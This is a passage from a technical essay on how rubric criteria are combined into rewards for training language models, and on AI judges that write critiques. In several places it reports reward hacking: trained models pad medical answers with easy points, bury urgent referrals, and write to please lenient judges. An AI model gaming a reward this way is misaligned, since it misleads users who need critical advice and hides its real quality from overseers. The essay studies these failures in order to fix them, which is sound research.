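The second answer scores higher, although a parent who followed it might keep a seriously ill baby at home. Raising the weight of the first criterion above 1.3 would reverse the result. But with five more optional criteria that only the second answer met, the weight would have to exceed 2.8. A long enough list of easy criteria can outweigh a critical one, whatever its weight.

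A judge giving one overall score could rate the first answer 8 and the second 3. ICLR's human reviewers didn't simply add up their criterion scores either. They gave more credit for an improvement in one criterion when the paper's other scores were high.

The problem gets worse in training because the model learns to produce whatever earns the most reward. It can easily add a reminder about feeding to every answer, but recognizing which babies need urgent care takes clinical reasoning it may not have. Explicit aggregation rewards each criterion equally, however hard it is to meet, so the model can raise its reward fastest by adding easy material. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model increases its reward without doing what the designers wanted.

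### Explicit rewards and longer answers

In November 2026, developers of a medical model compared the two methods while training Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The judge either checked each criterion separately or gave one rating based on the whole rubric. They tested the resulting models on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations that are difficult even for leading models, and on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant. The table shows the results after 200 training steps.

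| Measure | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |
| Positive criteria met during training | 89.6% | 72.9% |

Explicit aggregation scored higher than implicit aggregation on both HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional before the scores were adjusted for length, and lower afterward. During training, its answers grew to about twice the length of those under implicit aggregation. The adjustment on HealthBench Hard subtracts 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, which implies that answers averaged about 8,700 characters under explicit aggregation and 4,400 under implicit aggregation. On HealthBench Professional, the penalty is 2.94 points.

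The drop to 3.82 depends heavily on the size of this penalty, so it doesn't mean the answers were almost worthless. But explicit aggregation would lose its lead even with a much smaller penalty: anything above about 1.3 points per 1,000 characters on HealthBench Hard, or about 1 point on HealthBench Professional.

The developers suggest that an implicit reward stops rising once meeting more criteria no longer changes the judge's overall opinion, whereas an explicit reward rises with every criterion met. If so, the overall score indicates when an answer has covered enough, which a list of separate verdicts doesn't show unless someone adds a rule for that.

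The rating scale is another possible explanation. With only ten possible ratings, an answer that meets 25 of 30 criteria may get the same 9 as one that meets 27, and training would then not favor the more complete one. The judge may also have rated long answers lower for reasons unrelated to the rubric. This comparison can't separate these explanations, and the developers ran most of their training setups only once. A formula that caps the total could also remove the incentive to keep adding points, without any overall judgment.

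### Changing only the aggregation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests more directly whether compensation between criteria makes answers worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, each with a long checklist, and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the model's ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness was its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training never used these criteria. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both measures.

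Explicit aggregation raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of them was that the referral should not be buried in a long text. Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a consistent preference.

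The researchers then changed one part of the reward at a time. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Explicit | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Explicit, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Explicit, with triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, each of which must hold completely | 34.9 | 33.8 |
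| Implicit, with the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| The whole checklist rewritten as one pass-or-fail description | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, which is what the fever example would suggest for a long checklist. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording helped, and so did asking for one overall score.

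This is good evidence that adding up separate verdicts causes part of the damage, but most of it remains unexplained. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and implicit aggregation recovered 10.7. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to compensation between groups, because the rewards for different groups are still added together. But the single pass-or-fail description had no groups to offset one another, and its appropriateness was no higher.

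The judge may account for some of the rest. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the one used in training passed the explicitly trained model's answers while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them, up from about a quarter before training. The model may have learned to write answers that a lenient judge accepts. Combining that judge's verdicts differently wouldn't make it less lenient.

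Grouping worked almost as well as implicit aggregation, and the difference is within the variation between training runs. Most of the overall score's advantage over the sum could therefore come from treating some criteria as requirements, and little from qualities missing from the checklist. A better rule for combining the criteria can capture the part that comes from requirements.

Implicit aggregation also gave slightly higher coverage here, unlike in the Gemma comparison. The studies used different models, judges and length limits, so we can't say which of these caused the results to differ.

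### What the reward pays for

The researchers could detect the problem before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward.

| Edit to the answer | Explicit | Same criteria, grouped | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
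| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point, so only larger changes are informative. Under explicit aggregation, an answer could drop its most important advice, name one relevant item and still receive a higher reward. Grouping removed the benefit of naming relevant items but barely penalized the missing advice. Including a needless test did not lower the reward under explicit aggregation because no criterion ruled it out, so the researchers had to add that kind of condition to the rubric.

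The effect also varied across the four kinds of task compared. Explicit aggregation lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Medical criteria often require only that an answer mention something, whereas many science criteria require a derivation, so an answer that only names the right concept earns nothing. In science, implicit aggregation and word-for-word grouping recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting the groups recovered 7.5. The researchers couldn't explain why appropriateness rose in writing tasks.

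Sometimes the user wants breadth. On ResearchQA, which scores how fully a model answers scholarly questions, the explicitly trained model scored 62.9 and the one trained on rewritten groups scored 61.1. Adding up the points covered is a sensible way to grade a literature review, but a poor way to grade an answer to a parent who needs to know whether to go to the hospital.

### Repairs to the sum

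*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides a checklist into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the fever example, one group could contain the criteria on urgent care, aspirin and warning signs, with a combined weight of 2.6. The other three criteria would form a second group with a combined weight of 1.3. The first answer would then earn 2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67, as before, while the second answer would earn 1.3 / 3.9 = 0.33.

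Grouping also changes how much each improvement raises the score. Under explicit aggregation, a model that starts listing warning signs in every answer gains 0.7 / 3.9 = 0.18. With grouping, the gain depends on how often the model meets the group's other criteria. If it always avoids aspirin but recommends urgent care only 10% of the time, it gains 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.07 by listing warning signs. A model that already meets the other two criteria gains the full 0.67 by learning to recommend urgent care, compared with 0.26 under explicit aggregation.

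The rewritten version adds a failure clause to each group, a condition such as delaying urgent care that makes the whole group fail. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a small change given the variation between runs. Giving partial credit for each group made almost no difference, so the researchers don't claim that a strict pass-or-fail rule is best. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, similarly penalizes a whole dimension when an agent violates a criterion in it marked as non-negotiable.

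Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, model how criteria depend on one another. An answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. For a criterion that depends on one other, their method replaces the judge's score p with

adjusted score = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

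where q is the estimated probability that the answer meets the other criterion, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 when the criterion doesn't apply otherwise. Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.2 for factual accuracy. If accuracy is a strong prerequisite, the score for evidence falls to 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32.

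Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using the same kind of criterion scores, combined in three ways. Their method averaged 72.6 across medical, writing and legal tests, compared with 66.4 for a plain weighted sum and 64.0 for hard gating, which removes all credit for a criterion when its prerequisite fails. The three methods ranked in the same order with a second model.

In the other study, where grouping worked, the judge read a group of criteria and gave one verdict on whether they all held. Hard gating also groups criteria, but it combines separate verdicts, so one mistake can remove credit that an answer deserves. If a judge recognizes each met criterion 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect answer will pass five linked criteria only 59% of the time. The studies also used different tests. Lv and colleagues' gains are on HealthBench, which adds up separate points,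 so they don't show whether the answers became more appropriate for the user.

Another repair addresses judges whose scores vary more on some criteria than on others. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study judges that give continuous scores based on how much more probable "yes" is than "no". They define a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score for answers that meet it and its average score for answers that don't. If the gain is 10 for clarity and 2 for accuracy, clarity counts five times as much as accuracy even when both have the same weight.

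Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse, even when they used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that a criterion with a small gain often has noisy scores, and dividing by the small gain magnifies the noise.

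They had more success when they limited how far any one criterion could move the total. This produced better rankings than the other methods they compared, but they counted a ranking as correct if answers that met more criteria came first. By that standard, the second fever answer should rank higher. Their method corrects a judge's uneven scores but does not address the problem of compensation.

### Evidence that aggregation matters little

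Qian, Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *From Structure to Validity* (October 2026). They kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and varied only how they combined the verdicts into a total. They then checked how often the better of two answers got the higher score.

| How the total was computed | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted list | 73.2% | 73.0% |
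| Weights applied through a hierarchy | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| List with an alternative weighting | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Hierarchy with the alternative weighting | 72.5% | 71.3% |

More elaborate ways of totaling the criteria brought no consistent benefit. All four schemes are weighted sums, so this fits Dawes's finding that equal and even random weights often predict well. The study shows that adjusting the weights isn't worth much effort, but it doesn't test alternatives to a weighted sum, such as making a criterion a requirement or asking the grader for an overall judgment.

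Qian and colleagues found that judges assess criteria better in context. They edited good answers to violate particular criteria and asked a judge to identify exactly which ones. Among answers that violated one criterion, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 26.8% entirely right when it saw each criterion alone and 30.8% when it also saw the broader headings above each criterion. The headings helped in all six comparisons, which covered two judges and three kinds of edit. Grading each criterion separately can therefore lose information before anyone adds up the verdicts, because a short criterion may be ambiguous on its own.

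In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five grading methods on answers that experts had already graded. In the simplest method, a model read the whole rubric and gave a score in one step. In two others, the model graded parts separately and a formula combined the results. The remaining two only refined the rubric or the prompt, and seldom improved on the simplest method. The table shows the average distance from the experts' grade for whole-rubric grading and grading in parts, as a percentage of the scale, with the range across five models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

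| Task | What the experts' grade measured | Whole rubric at once | Parts graded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | Overall quality, from 1 to 6 | 12–14% | 14–18% |
| 596 responses to harmful requests | How many of three experts thought the model had complied | 10–15% | 20–39% |
| 48 biology answers | Performance on a list of 1 to 22 items | 12–26% | 14–16% |
| Records of AI agents ordering DNA | Success at the task, from 0 to 6 | 4–11% | 8–13% |

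Grading the whole rubric at once did clearly better on the harmful requests and usually did better on the essays. For both tasks, however, OpenAI's o4-mini, rather than the experts, had split the original rubric into separate criteria, and an algorithm had chosen their weights using 85 artificial examples. That conversion could explain why the separate criteria did worse, and Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted the artificial examples too closely. The essay experts had also given holistic scores, so a grader that did the same had an advantage.

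The biology task is a fairer test of itemized grading, because experts had written a list of items for each question. The three smaller models were more accurate when they checked one item at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26% to 16%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better when they checked the whole list at once, with errors of 12% and 13% compared with 14% and 15%. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. All five models are far behind the current best ones, which may handle long lists better.

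The RAND results support starting with a single prompt, especially when the experts' own grades are holistic. They don't show that separate criteria are always worse, and they can't show what would happen if another model were trained on the grades.

### Grading answers and training on the grades

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between grading existing answers and using the grades as a target. Most existing answers weren't written to exploit a rubric, and those that give good minor advice usually get the main decision right too, so a sum and a stricter rule will mostly rank them the same way.

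Suppose that 3 out of 100 ordinary answers about the feverish baby, like the second answer, give thorough minor advice but don't mention urgent care. An evaluator who adds up criteria will misjudge those three, which will barely lower the overall accuracy. But in training, those three answers get high rewards, so the model learns to write more like them. By the end of training, most of its answers could have the same flaw.

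One result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fits this explanation. The researchers also trained a model to imitate published answers, each the highest-scoring of six attempts on the rubric. This raised the model's appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3. Choosing the best of six by rubric score therefore did no visible harm, although training against an explicit reward for hundreds of steps did a lot of harm. The comparison is imperfect because the published answers may have come from stronger models.

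The problem can also develop quickly during training. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness under explicit aggregation fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. With rewritten groups, it was still 50.3 after 50 steps but ended at 35.3. A developer who tested the grouped reward only on a short run could easily have missed most of the decline.

### What explicit totals offer in return

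An implicit score of 3 for the second fever answer would give the better ranking, but it wouldn't show what was wrong. The explicit total of 0.74 comes with six verdicts, and the first shows that the answer never mentioned urgent care. Across thousands of answers, a developer could see that answers fail this criterion far more often than the others and add training examples on triage. An overall judgment reveals less about any one criterion, as Motwani and colleagues argued for comparisons between stories.

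Separate verdicts also make it possible to check the judge one criterion at a time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts with physicians' on the 34 criteria used to measure appropriateness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model averaged 0.62 and a typical physician 0.65. The model matched physicians on emergency referrals (both 0.65) but did worse at judging whether an answer had the right level of detail for a complex question (0.45 compared with 0.57). Checking only overall scores could have shown that the judge was slightly worse than a physician, but not which criteria it judged less reliably.

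A total is also easier to correct. If a pediatrician objects to the advice about light clothing, the developer can delete that criterion and recompute every total from the saved verdicts, without having the judge reread any answers. The second answer's reward becomes 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72. With an implicit score, the developer has to change the rubric and grade every answer again, and has no record of how much the faulty criterion influenced the old scores.

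Developers can keep some of these advantages without adding up every criterion. If they group the criteria, the judge still gives two to five verdicts per answer, enough to show whether the model failed to recognize an emergency or only gave poor advice about care at home. Developers could also train on an overall score and have the judge grade each criterion separately on a sample of answers, which would show whether answers were meeting more of the criteria as the overall score rose.

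## AI judges and AI help for human raters

A developer who trains a model on overall scores can ask the AI judge to explain them, and many AI judges now write a critique before they score. The critique may not give the actual reasons for the score, because a language model can write sensible reasons and still produce a number that depends on something else.

### From critique to score

An ordinary reward model reads a response and outputs a number straight away. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, had the model write a critique first. An extra layer then read the prompt, the response and the critique, and output the reward. The training had three steps:

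1. The model learned to write critiques by imitating those of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B.
2. It wrote its own critiques of the training responses, and these replaced the larger model's.
3. The extra layer learned to score responses with these critiques in view, using the Bradley–Terry loss, while the model kept practicing critiques.

The second step matters because, in use, the layer receives only the model's own critiques. Ankner and colleagues also trained versions that skipped this step and used the larger model's critiques throughout. When they used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, skipping the step lowered the picked responses' win rate by 3.31 points for a small model and 1.56 points for a large one. Both drops are larger than the method's advantage over ordinary reward models on this test (1.84 and 0.89 points).

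On RewardBench, the critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 points for the small model and 5.84 for the large one. The comparison slightly favors the critique-writing models, because they also learned from the 405B model's explanations, while the ordinary ones learned only from its preferences. Some of the gain may therefore come from what the explanations taught them. That is unlikely to account for all of it, since *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* reports gains of 3.7% to 7.3% from critiques that the reward model generated itself.

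DeepSeek's reward model, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does not use the extra layer. It first writes principles suited to the request, then critiques each response against them, and then writes a score from 1 to 10 for each response. A program extracts these scores from the text. Training rewards the model whenever the best response gets the highest score, without checking the critique itself.

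The principles and critiques differ each time the model runs, so developers can run it many times and add up the scores. They can also train a second model to recognize poor critiques, then drop the worse half before adding up the rest. Liu and colleagues compared several designs built on the same base model, Gemma 2 27B. The table shows each design's average over four benchmarks and its results on two of them.

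| Design | Average | Tasks with checkable answers | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 68.6 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| Critique, then a number from an extra layer | 68.7 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| Principles, critique and score in one text | 69.9 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| The same, with 32 runs added up | 71.0 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
| The same, keeping the better half of the runs | 72.8 | 63.2 | 70.3 |

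Writing one critique added at most 1.3 points to the average, much less than in the 2024 experiments. It helped a lot with broad judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness but hurt performance on tasks with checkable answers, where the design that output only a number did best. Most of the improvement came from running the judge repeatedly and discarding poor critiques. Developers can't improve an ordinary reward model this way because it gives the same number every time.

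A critique can also matter less as the judge gets stronger. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether judges' scores for single answers agreed with their choices between pairs, with and without written explanations. Without explanations, consistency generally fell on easy pairs. On hard pairs, it fell by 52% for Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, but a few top models stayed stable or became slightly more consistent. This suggests that strong models can do much of their evaluation without writing it out, though the test measured consistency rather than accuracy.

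### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

A judge that guesses between two responses will be right half the time, so training that rewards only correct verdicts also rewards many bad critiques.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges pick the right response for the wrong reason. In the paper's example, a user has frozen during a presentation. One response is sympathetic, and the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The judge rightly prefers the sympathetic response, but only because it uses bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, write reference reasons for each verdict and check whether each judge's critique contained the decisive ones. The table shows results on the HelpSteer3 pairs, where Gemini based its reference reasons on people's written comments.

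| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts whose reasons didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |

Gemini's own figure means little, because it was comparing its critiques with references it had also written. Comparing the first two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, is more useful. They were almost equally accurate, and the reward rose steadily when Lai and colleagues used each to train the same small model. But on outside tests, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

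In this case, the judges' reasons contained information that their verdicts lacked. A judge that scores responses higher for having bullet points will often be right about existing responses, because good responses often have them, but a model in training can simply add more bullet points. Two judges are too few to prove that bad reasons caused the collapse, since the judges also differed in other ways.

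Rewarding only verdicts can make the reasons worse. After such training, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on these pairs rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts whose reasons didn't match the reference also rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded a correct verdict only if its reasons matched, that share fell to 29.2% and accuracy reached 76.3%.

However, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that a critique can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while making unsupported claims. They instead check whether the critique's claims are true, whether it covers the important differences between the responses, and whether the verdict follows from it. The critique's overall quality is the geometric mean of these three scores. Because the geometric mean multiplies the scores, a critique can't make up for false claims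 by covering everything.

The check on whether the verdict follows uses a worst case. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3, and each comparison runs from −1 (response B is far better) to 1 (response A is far better). A critique prefers A and establishes that A's advantage in accuracy is at least 0.4, but it doesn't mention clarity. B could then be far clearer, so the least support the critique gives its verdict is

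0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.02

The verdict doesn't follow, because a reader who accepts everything in the critique could still prefer B. If the critique had established that the responses were equally clear, the support would be 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the verdict would follow. Omitting a criterion is therefore different from calling it a tie. When a verdict is right but doesn't follow from the critique, the judge either guessed or used something the critique left out.

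Sun and colleagues trained judges to prefer the better-supported of two critiques that reached the same correct verdict. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this raised the accuracy of a judge based on Qwen3-8B from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can detect subtle differences between responses. Accuracy also rose from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult reasoning that counts a verdict only if it stays the same when the order of the responses is swapped. Some of the gain may come from having more to train on, because verdicts alone provide nothing to compare when every sampled verdict is correct.

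Human critiques can also teach a judge which reasons matter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had 60,000 pairs of responses with preference labels, but only 12,000 of these also had people's written comments. They trained one model to predict the points a good critique should cover, and another to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's score is

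q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three of five points right and omits the other two scores 6 / 8 = 0.75. If it misstates one of those two instead of omitting it, it scores 6 / 9 = 0.67. The judge receives this score as a bonus only when its verdict is correct.

With this method, a judge based on Gemma 3 12B averaged 70.3% accuracy over seven benchmarks. Without the bonus, accuracy was 68.2%, and the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. A critique counted as unreliable if GPT-5.5 judged that no more than half of its main arguments agreed with a human critique. People also leave out or misidentify the reasons for their judgments, so this measures agreement with what they wrote, not necessarily with why they judged as they did.

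The bonus also made the judge more useful for training. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a small model with the full judge and another with a judge that had learned from verdicts alone. Before this training, the model scored 84.8% on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. Its score fell to 83.7% with the verdict-trained judge and rose to 87.1% with the full judge.

### Whether the score moves with the reasons

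A researcher can test whether a score depends on a critique by changing only the critique and checking whether the score changes. Running a critique-writing judge several times on the same response is a similar test. Liu and colleagues found that when an extra layer produced the score, the critiques changed a lot between runs but the score hardly varied. Averaging eight runs raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 points for their own design. The layer also had the response as input, so it may have learned to rely on that and mostly ignore the critique. Alternatively, the critiques may have made the same points in different words.

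In another experiment, the critiques clearly did affect accuracy. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) trained versions of the same small reward model with critiques from different sources. On reasoning questions, its accuracy was 54.5% without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo and 43.1%, which is worse than chance, with critiques from a weak model. A larger reward model's accuracy rose from 71.8% without critiques to 73.9% with the weak model's critiques, perhaps because it could judge the responses well enough to disregard bad critiques.

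Other tests keep the texts the same and change something that should not affect the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to compare two summaries of a document. In most of the tests, the summaries were paraphrases with the same content, but one was labeled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarizing program. The researchers first swapped the labels, then showed the correct ones. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of cases.

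In a related test, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text. This moved 4% to 11% of direct verdicts toward the padded summary, and 30% to 55% of the explanations reflected the padding, for instance by praising the summary's detail. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding increased the share of shifted verdicts to between 9% and 14%, because the list of criteria gave them more ways to credit the padding.

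Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed drastically when labels appeared, even if the verdict stayed the same, but this result is harder to believe. The average change was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, two explanations of the same summaries would then differ more than texts on unrelated subjects usually do. The revisions after the labels changed are also puzzling, because the wrong labels had barely moved the direct verdicts toward the summary they favored. The study reports no confidence intervals, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

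### Scores that say more or less than the review

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, January 2026) compared models' scores for research papers with the reviews the models wrote alongside them. The study used 58 journal articles from one university department, whose own experts had given them confidential ratings and reports. Three models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reviewed each article 30 times, scoring it on a four-point scale for originality, significance and rigor. The models' average scores correlated moderately with the experts' ratings.

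The scores were about as good when the models were given only the title and abstract. In one such review, GPT-4o wrote that the article needed more detail on its sample and methods of analysis, although the full text contained these details. Scores produced this way still helped to rank the articles. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models were guessing at quality instead of evaluating it. The guesses have some value for a reader who only wants a ranking, but an author who tried to fix the problems in the review would waste time.

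The written criticism was also only loosely connected to the score. One GPT-4o review gave the top score but also suggested ways to strengthen the work. The two can be consistent, since an excellent paper can still be improved, and the models may suggest improvements by default because users so often want them. The articles that experts rated low are more revealing. An expert wrote that one study might be useful where it took place but was unlikely to matter elsewhere. The models' reviews mentioned a similar weakness, limited generalizability, but gave it far less weight and called the study internationally excellent.

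Gemini's scores varied much less than its reviews could have justified. When given the full PDFs, it gave a score of 3 in 95.2% of its 1,740 reviews. Readers can't learn much about an article from a score that is nearly always 3, whatever the review contains. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and staff had chosen all the articles as their best work, so newer models and a wider range of papers could give different results.

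GPT-4o's ratings of ICLR papers, by contrast, followed closely from its own criterion scores. A rating is easier to match to other scores than to prose, which rarely implies one exact score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses an AI auditor to check whether a judge's explanation supports its score from 0 to 10. The auditor's instructions allow small differences in how the judge quantifies partial success. If an explanation fits a 6 and a 7 equally well, the choice between them could reflect something the explanation omits, or just noise.

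In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared how well OpenAI's language models could recognize flawed answers with how well they could describe the flaws. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't express as critiques. The models are now very old, but the result gives one reason to keep an AI judge's overall score even when its critique looks complete.

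### Tying scores to quoted text

A developer can tie a judge's scores more closely to its written evidence by making the judge collect that evidence before it scores. Tapwal and colleagues had their judges write notes on each criterion, quoting the texts but giving no verdict. The judges could not change these notes afterward and had to score each criterion from them alone. These scores then determined the verdict. With this method, revealing the true labels changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts, and padding a summary changed no more than 2%.

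Judges working from fixed notes also correctly called two equivalent summaries a tie 82% to 94% of the time, while judges giving direct verdicts almost never did. But a judge that called everything a tie would be unaffected by misleading labels too, so the tests don't show that fixed notes help a judge recognize a better summary.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to scoring against a rubric. A model first turns the rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every text. For each item, the judge answers 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence that a program can check against the text. Each quality's score is the sum of its items' answers divided by the maximum possible sum, then mapped onto that quality's scale. For example, answers of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 6/10, which becomes a 4 on a scale from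 1 to 6. A final formula, fitted to 200 texts with human scores, converts these results into an overall score.

On a large set of student essays, the checklist's agreement with human scores was 0.71 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), compared with 0.46 when the same model, GPT-4o mini, read the rubric and gave one number. Part of the difference comes from fitting the checklist's formula to human scores. When Hong and colleagues also fitted the single number to human scores, its agreement rose to 0.54. This comparison still favors the checklist somewhat, because its formula could weight each quality separately to match the human scores, while the other formula had only one number to adjust.

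The quotations contributed little to accuracy. Removing them lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05 on four sets of texts, which is about the size of the statistical uncertainty. Their main benefit is that a person can check them. A teacher who disagrees with a 2 for "uses evidence from the source" can look at the cited sentence. But the program only confirms that the quotation appears in the text, so the teacher still has to decide whether it justifies the score.

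### AI critics and human raters

People can also use an AI critique in their own evaluations. It may help them find more faults or reach a better overall verdict, but it may do one without the other. For example, a rater who learns of five trivial errors may give a good essay too low a score.

The evidence that AI helps human raters is strongest for finding faults. In the 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, people looked for flaws in short summaries that answered a question about a passage. With critiques from a model, they found about 50% more. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead.

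OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find mistakes in computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). To create training examples, contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them as a reviewer would. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

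The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless". AI criticism could therefore change a verdict, since a rater who learned of a real error would presumably no longer give the top rating. But the study mainly compared critiques, and raters given a better list of bugs would not necessarily choose the better of two programs more often, because when both contain bugs, they still have to decide which bugs matter more.

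False criticisms can also mislead people. In Gupta and colleagues' study of medical notes, the count of unsupported sentences more than doubled after an adjudicator saw an AI judge's output, and some of the increase may have come from the adjudicator deferring to the AI.

### Translations with errors marked in advance

Machine translation evaluations are more complete, because annotators both mark errors and give an overall score. In standard Error Span Annotation, annotators find every error themselves. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2025) had an AI system mark likely errors first. Annotators could delete or change these marks and add their own before rating the whole translation. The system was set to mark too much rather than too little, because rejecting a false mark is easier than finding a missed error.

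The time spent per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, and Zouhar and colleagues judged the annotations to be as good as before. The time saved per translation may be proportionally smaller. If the AI's marks increase the number of marked errors, the time per error falls even when the annotator spends just as long on the translation. The researchers estimate that skipping translations in which the AI finds no errors could save almost another 25% of the budget, although nobody would then catch the errors it had missed.

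They also tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests, and found little of it. This is encouraging, but annotators in this task can check each mark against the source sentence. A claim that a paper lacks originality would be harder to check.

To test whether an AI's error marks influence annotators, researchers can plant false marks and leave some real errors unmarked, then measure how often annotators correct these mistakes and whether their overall scores return to what they would have been without them. Agreement between annotators can't show this influence, because two people who start with the same AI marks will tend to finish with similar ones, whether the marks are right or wrong.

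### Scoring before or after seeing the AI's critique

If an AI writes the whole critique and a person adds only an overall score, the score is worth having if I(Q; S | C) > 0, in the notation used earlier, where C is now the AI's critique. This requires the person to notice something the critique leaves out, or to weigh its points better than a reader of the critique would.

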